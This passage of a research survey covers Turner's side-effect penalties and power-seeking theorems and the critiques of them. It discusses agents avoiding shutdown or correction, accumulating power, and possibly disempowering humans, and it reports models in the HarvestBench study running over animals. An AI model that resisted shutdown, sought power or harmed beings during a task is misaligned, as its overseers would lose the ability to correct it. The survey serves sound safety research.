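Neither experiment showed exactly what problem AUP was solving. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) formulates that problem as a game between a human and an AI assistant. The human knows the true reward function and announces it at some later step. Until then, the assistant knows only which goals are plausible and how likely each one is. It cannot learn anything by watching the human, unlike the assistant in Fern and Tadepalli's earlier model.

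Their example is an Uber driver without a passenger, who does not know the next destination but can wait somewhere convenient for many likely customers. In general, the assistant should balance the reward it earns now, averaged over the plausible goals, against how well it can later pursue whichever goal the human announces.

The balance takes a simple form if the human has the same chance, p, of announcing the goal at every step. The assistant should then act as if each state s were worth

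(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s)

and discount later steps by (1 − p)γ. Here R̄(s) is the average reward in that state across the plausible goals, and V̄(s) is the average of the most it could earn from there on each goal. The sooner the announcement is likely to come, the more the assistant should care about keeping its options open.

The researchers then returned to Options and Damage, where they let AUP and an ordinary agent act for ten steps, revealed a new goal, and calculated how well each could do from that point. They repeated this with 1,000 random goals. AUP did better on 78% of them in Options but on only 49% in Damage, where its average advantage was small and its median result was slightly worse. The researchers did not know why the results differed. When the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, AUP had a large advantage in both, as they expected, because it was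 designed for such cases.

The theory supports keeping options open, but it does not fully justify AUP. Gaining ability is good for the assistant in the game, whereas AUP penalises it. The game also assumes that the human's announcement always arrives, so the assistant cannot prevent its own correction. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that in a shared world an agent might use greater power to avoid correction. They had not proved that AUP solves the game, and they wrote that the choice of comparison was still "more of an art than a science".

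Simulations like these can show that a penalty changes behaviour as intended, and they can easily expose bad incentives, as Offset and Correction did. They also let researchers measure side effects exactly, because they decide beforehand which changes count. Outside a simulation, nobody has a list of which changes count, and the agent may have no harmless way to do nothing. The agents in these games also could not deceive anyone, copy themselves or gather resources, so the tests provide little evidence about AI that could. Even with a perfect theory of what goals an agent should have, researchers would still need to train it to have them, which Turner and colleagues called the top technical challenge in AI alignment.

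### Turner's later view and work on language models

By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner was less hopeful about using AUP on very powerful AI. He imagined a knob that sets how much impact an AI system may have. He argued that even if the knob worked, companies would compete to turn it up a little further, and one would probably go too far. He still thought the method might help with practical problems, such as keeping a robot from breaking things.

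In 2022, after finishing his doctorate, Turner called AUP pointless for aligning human-level AI, though he was still pleased that one random goal could produce cautious behaviour in a complicated game. In 2024 he wrote that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected it to come from robotics and reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, but it had come from learning language. He found it hard to imagine a robot with a language model's understanding breaking vases because it took "clean the room" too literally, although it might break them by accident. He suggested that AUP could one day train language-model agents to check with their users before drastic actions, but added that asking them to check might be enough.

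*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on language-model agents has mostly looked at side effects when evaluating finished systems. Some tools also block risky actions from outside the model, including actions that are hard to reverse. The closest test of Turner's first suggestion is Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which identifies three limits of AUP: it has to calculate the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it cannot guarantee how often harm will occur.

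Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other AI models. Each "overseer" scores the proposed action and a safe fallback, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The program raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it a little after a safe one. Overman and Bayati proved that this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target, provided a harmless fallback is always available and every overseer panel's scores distinguish that fallback from the alternatives.

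They tried this in text adventures where the player faces moral choices, with five smaller Claude models overseeing a larger one. In one game, the unrestricted agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5. A target of 5% cut violations to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5. In a second experiment, a panel of weaker models also kept a stronger coding agent's harmful actions close to the chosen limits.

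This shows that a penalty similar in form to AUP's can work on language models, but it does not test the idea that made AUP unusual. In the text adventures, the researchers told the overseers to look for particular kinds of harm, such as dishonesty and unfairness. In the coding experiment, they asked them only to look for anything suspicious or inconsistent with the project's style, without saying what flaws to expect. That is closer to AUP, but those overseers were still looking for signs of trouble, whereas AUP's random goals contain no information about harm. The program also needs to find out when harm has occurred, and a limit on the average rate offers little protection against a single catastrophe.

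Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, used an extension of AUP to limit the impact of a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Limiting impact is one of five separate objectives that Nayebi gave the agent in order of priority. The paper contains proofs about when the agent stays safe, but no trials with language models.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on whether asking a model to behave morally is enough. Nine language models directed tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little more fuel. Told to behave as moral agents, the models killed between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met. All nine almost always avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they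 understood the controls.

Without the moral instruction, all six models tested with step-by-step reasoning in both conditions killed more than 84% of the animals. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3% to 18%, even with the moral instruction. The models may have treated the harvest as a game, since the prompt stated that flattening an animal carried no penalty. But the results are evidence against relying on a language model's understanding alone, because the models had information about the animal and what avoiding it would require, and their behavior still depended heavily on the wording of their instructions.

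## The theorems on power-seeking and what they establish

While working on AUP, Turner also looked for a mathematical account of why an agent might gather power. Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued informally for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few means, such as staying active and gaining resources, serve most goals. For example, a robot tasked with fetching coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, thought that such worries projected human drives onto machines.

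Turner recalls that when he began in 2019, only one paper had tried to formalise the thesis, and only in a toy setting. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proved a version of it for Markov decision processes. Tadepalli was one of the five authors, with Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch of Berkeley. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### What power means

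Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability, from a given state, to achieve goals drawn from some distribution:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function drawn from the distribution, V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect under R starting from state s, and E is the average over all the reward functions in the distribution. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front turns the total into a reward per step and stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a V* of 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first reward leaves γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives 1.

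Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of a single draw, ½. An agent that can choose among three end states and stay in the best one has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three draws.

The definition fits everyday cases, since money helps with many goals and being tied up hinders most of them. But it does not refer to other people, so an agent alone on a grid can count as very powerful.

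### How the theorem counts goals

Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down for good, and the other lets it choose among end states A, B and C. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and these three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. An agent that cares only about where it ends up therefore does best by avoiding shutdown in three quarters of the assignments.

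The 2021 proof works by swapping rewards. If a goal makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives a goal that makes A the best. Every goal that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with its own counterpart that favours staying on, so at least half of the goals that favour either option favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and listing all the versions of it that come from shuffling its rewards among the states, a list they call its orbit. Most reward functions favour one option over another, in this sense, if at least as many versions in every orbit favour the first as favour the second. All versions count equally, although Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

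The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can observe it completely, and that the agent follows an optimal policy. Finally, the environment must be symmetric in the sense that, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, the options following one action include a copy of the options following the other. In the example, the agent would stay in A forever, just as it would stay shut down, so swapping the labels of those two states is enough.

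Discounting makes this symmetry hard to find, because the routes must match as well as the destinations. In the example, the agent reaches shutdown in one step but must pass through an intermediate state to reach A. If that state gives no reward, shutdown gives 3 per step and A gives 4 per step, going to A is better only when γ is above 0.75. The delay makes no difference to an agent that maximises average reward, the objective Tadepalli had studied in the 1990s. The paper's main theorem therefore uses average reward and compares only the states, or cycles of states, where an agent can end up.

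The theorem in this form covers much larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible cycles open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The result is not true by definition, as Turner and colleagues show with an example in which seeking power is usually a mistake. One action keeps three long-run outcomes open, and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. With random rewards, the first action gives the agent more power (¾ against ⅔), but it is optimal for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest.

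Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents rarely behave optimally or see everything relevant, and designers try to choose good reward functions.

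### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally and found that a simpler property, retargetability, is enough. A way of making decisions is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead to the first set, shuffling those settings can make it lead to the second. The settings can be a reward function or any other numbers that affect the decision.

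The 2021 paper had left open whether several possible swaps guarantee a larger majority than half. Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. In the example with four end states, each goal that favours shutdown can be changed in three ways:

| Goal | Shutdown | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shutdown swapped with A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Shutdown swapped with B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
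| Shutdown swapped with C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The six goals that favour shutdown have 18 different variants that do not, which gives the three-to-one ratio. In general, if each setting that leads to the first set has n variants that lead to the second, and no two settings share a variant, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

The result covers a wide range of agents. Turner lists agents that choose better options more often but not always, agents that settle for any option that is good enough, and, under certain assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning. It even covers agents that seek the worst outcome. In the example, shutdown has the lowest reward in only six of the 24 cases, so an agent that minimises reward also avoids it three quarters of the time. So does an agent that picks an end state at random. The breadth of the result is impressive,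 but it also shows that an agent can "tend to seek power" in this sense without pursuing anything.

Turner and Tadepalli's longest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. They ask whether a trained agent will leave the first room if its reward depends on the items it holds at the end. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to get out, so no choice of item values can make its agent leave. A better algorithm might learn to reach the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If its agent stays in the first room for the key there, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values sends the agent out for the sword, so this algorithm is retargetable and DQN is not.

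Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, because a useful method can train an agent to do many different things. They argue that agents of the time were safe in this respect only because they could not learn anything as complicated as keeping themselves switched on against their designers' wishes. The game analysis is a semi-formal argument rather than an experiment, and they call the step from games to the real world speculation.

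The result also depends on whether the shuffled rewards attach to actions or to later outcomes. Suppose the player in the game will die unless it climbs down the ladder, one of five possible first actions. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four under most reward functions, and die. The tendency to survive appears only when the rewards attach to later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, if they can be retargeted only between actions.

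### From keeping options open to taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that only the third supports the usual argument for existential risk, and that it does not follow from the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

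In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad applies this to the 2021 theorem. An agent can gain power in Turner's sense by putting itself in a better position to save whales or help people. Keeping options open may not require dominating anyone either. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could remove options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a proof of catastrophic risk, but Turner and his coauthors had already said that it was not one. The objection does more to weaken their conjecture about resources, for which they gave little argument.

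The most direct reply to the 2024 paper is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by another philosopher, Tarsney (2025). He thinks the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth, and tries to show this without assuming that agents maximise a sum of rewards. In his model, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, with random preferences over the final outcomes. If one of two choices lets the agent do everything the other would allow and more, the agent is more likely to take it. If that choice widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will accept at least a small risk to do so.

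Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can settle all of them. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, with 20% for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes should choose the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 80%, but an agent that wants only one should choose the second, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. Which option offers more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

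However, this problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. With most goals, the agent would then do better by taking that power, unless it already expected to do very well or would lose too much by trying. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky. He also does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

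The dispute is therefore partly about circumstances. Thorstad is right that an interest in options does not imply an interest in world domination. Tarsney still gives a reason to worry if domination becomes easy, but his argument depends on agents that lack Thorstad's scruples about robbing the bank. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Thorstad's about the informal thesis. It argues that the case from instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions, and the empirical case needs much more evidence, to show that AI systems will be catastrophically hard to shut down.

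### Whether real goals are like shuffled ones

Thorstad's other objections concern the counting. In the 2026 paper, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. In the earlier example, replacing shutdown with ten such states would give 13 end states, and the best one would be in Dreamland for about 77% of goals.

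If this result reliably predicts behaviour, designers can easily solve the shutdown problem. If it does not, perhaps because a clever agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, then counting states was not a reliable way to predict behaviour in the original example either. There seems to be no published reply to this argument. The theorem still holds, since it concerns whatever environment someone specifies. But the argument shows that predictions about real agents depend heavily on how the model divides the world into states, much as what happened to the player in Montezuma's Revenge depended on whether the rewards were attached to actions or outcomes.

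Thorstad also argues that we can infer little about an agent with one particular goal from facts about shuffled goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on these outcomes would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes would increase the number of shuffled values that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, he expects an intelligent AI system with reasonable training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

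Krakovna and Kramar (2023), both at DeepMind, Google's AI company, had already addressed part of this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They asked what happens if training restricts the goals an agent can have, and considered only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Such goals can still favour different behaviour in situations that never came up. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's experience equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

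Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Training never involved the states ahead, so their rewards can be shuffled without contradicting what the agent learned. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If there are n such states and γ is high enough, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals. With three such states, the minimum share is again three quarters.

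This answers the complaint that the theorems ignore training, but only by making other strong assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, training must select that goal at random from all the compatible ones, and nothing the agent saw in training can be reachable from the new situation. Thorstad's point about the old lady challenges the assumption of random selection, because people who have learned not to rob her usually extend the lesson to crimes they have never considered. CoinRun gives some support to both sides. The agent learned the wrong goal from correct rewards, but its mistake followed a simple pattern in its training and was hardly random. The proof also compares one shutdown state with many others, so Dreamland is a problem for it too.

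Thorstad's evidence that modern AI would learn the right lesson is not very strong either. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer is weak evidence of how it will act. The HarvestBench models' treatment of animals, for example, depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions.

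Evaluations of language models, including *ShutdownMod* (2026) and *Instrumental Choices* (2026), cite the 2021 paper. These tests can show what particular models do, but if a model resisted shutdown in one of them, that would not confirm a theorem about the proportion of shuffled goals that favour survival, because the model might have learned to resist for a different reason.

### Turner's change of mind

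Turner has become one of the sharper critics of his own theorems. In the 2021 interview on AXRP, he took the first paper as a reason to doubt that people should build AI by giving it a rule for ranking outcomes and having it find the best one. He went further in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. Such an agent would choose receiving the reward for eating pizza without eating any over eating the pizza and receiving no reward. Turner argued that rewards strengthen some kinds of behaviour by changing the network during training, but the agent need not end up pursuing reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to one family of training methods, which includes PPO.

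If he is right, a theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function may have little bearing on an agent trained with that function. In October 2024, Turner wrote that he felt conflicted about both papers because they treat reward as the agent's goal. He was proud of the mathematics and did not suggest that the proofs were wrong. But he sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper, to stop it misleading people into thinking that optimal policies help predict whether trained agents will seek power. He has added disclaimers to it instead.

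Turner thinks better of the sequel. He says that it makes the same mistake less strongly, because it discusses learned policies and does not require them to be optimal, and that it "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic agents. Its central condition is that changing the reward changes what the trained agent does. This can be true even if the agent never aims at reward, which partly answers Turner's objection. It is still an open question whether rewards shape an agent's goals in the regular way that shuffling requires, which Turner and Tadepalli had presented as speculation. By September 2024 Turner was no longer very pessimistic about technical alignment, and most of his remaining worry was about people misusing AI.

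Tadepalli does not seem to have commented publicly on the dispute, and Turner's reflections do not include Tadepalli's view. The closest he has come to a statement is the sequel, which he wrote with Turner as his only coauthor. In it, they warn that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will tend to produce agents that seek power over the world. They also list cases where the results are not a concern or do not apply, such as an AI system whose aims match human interests or one whose decisions are not retargetable.
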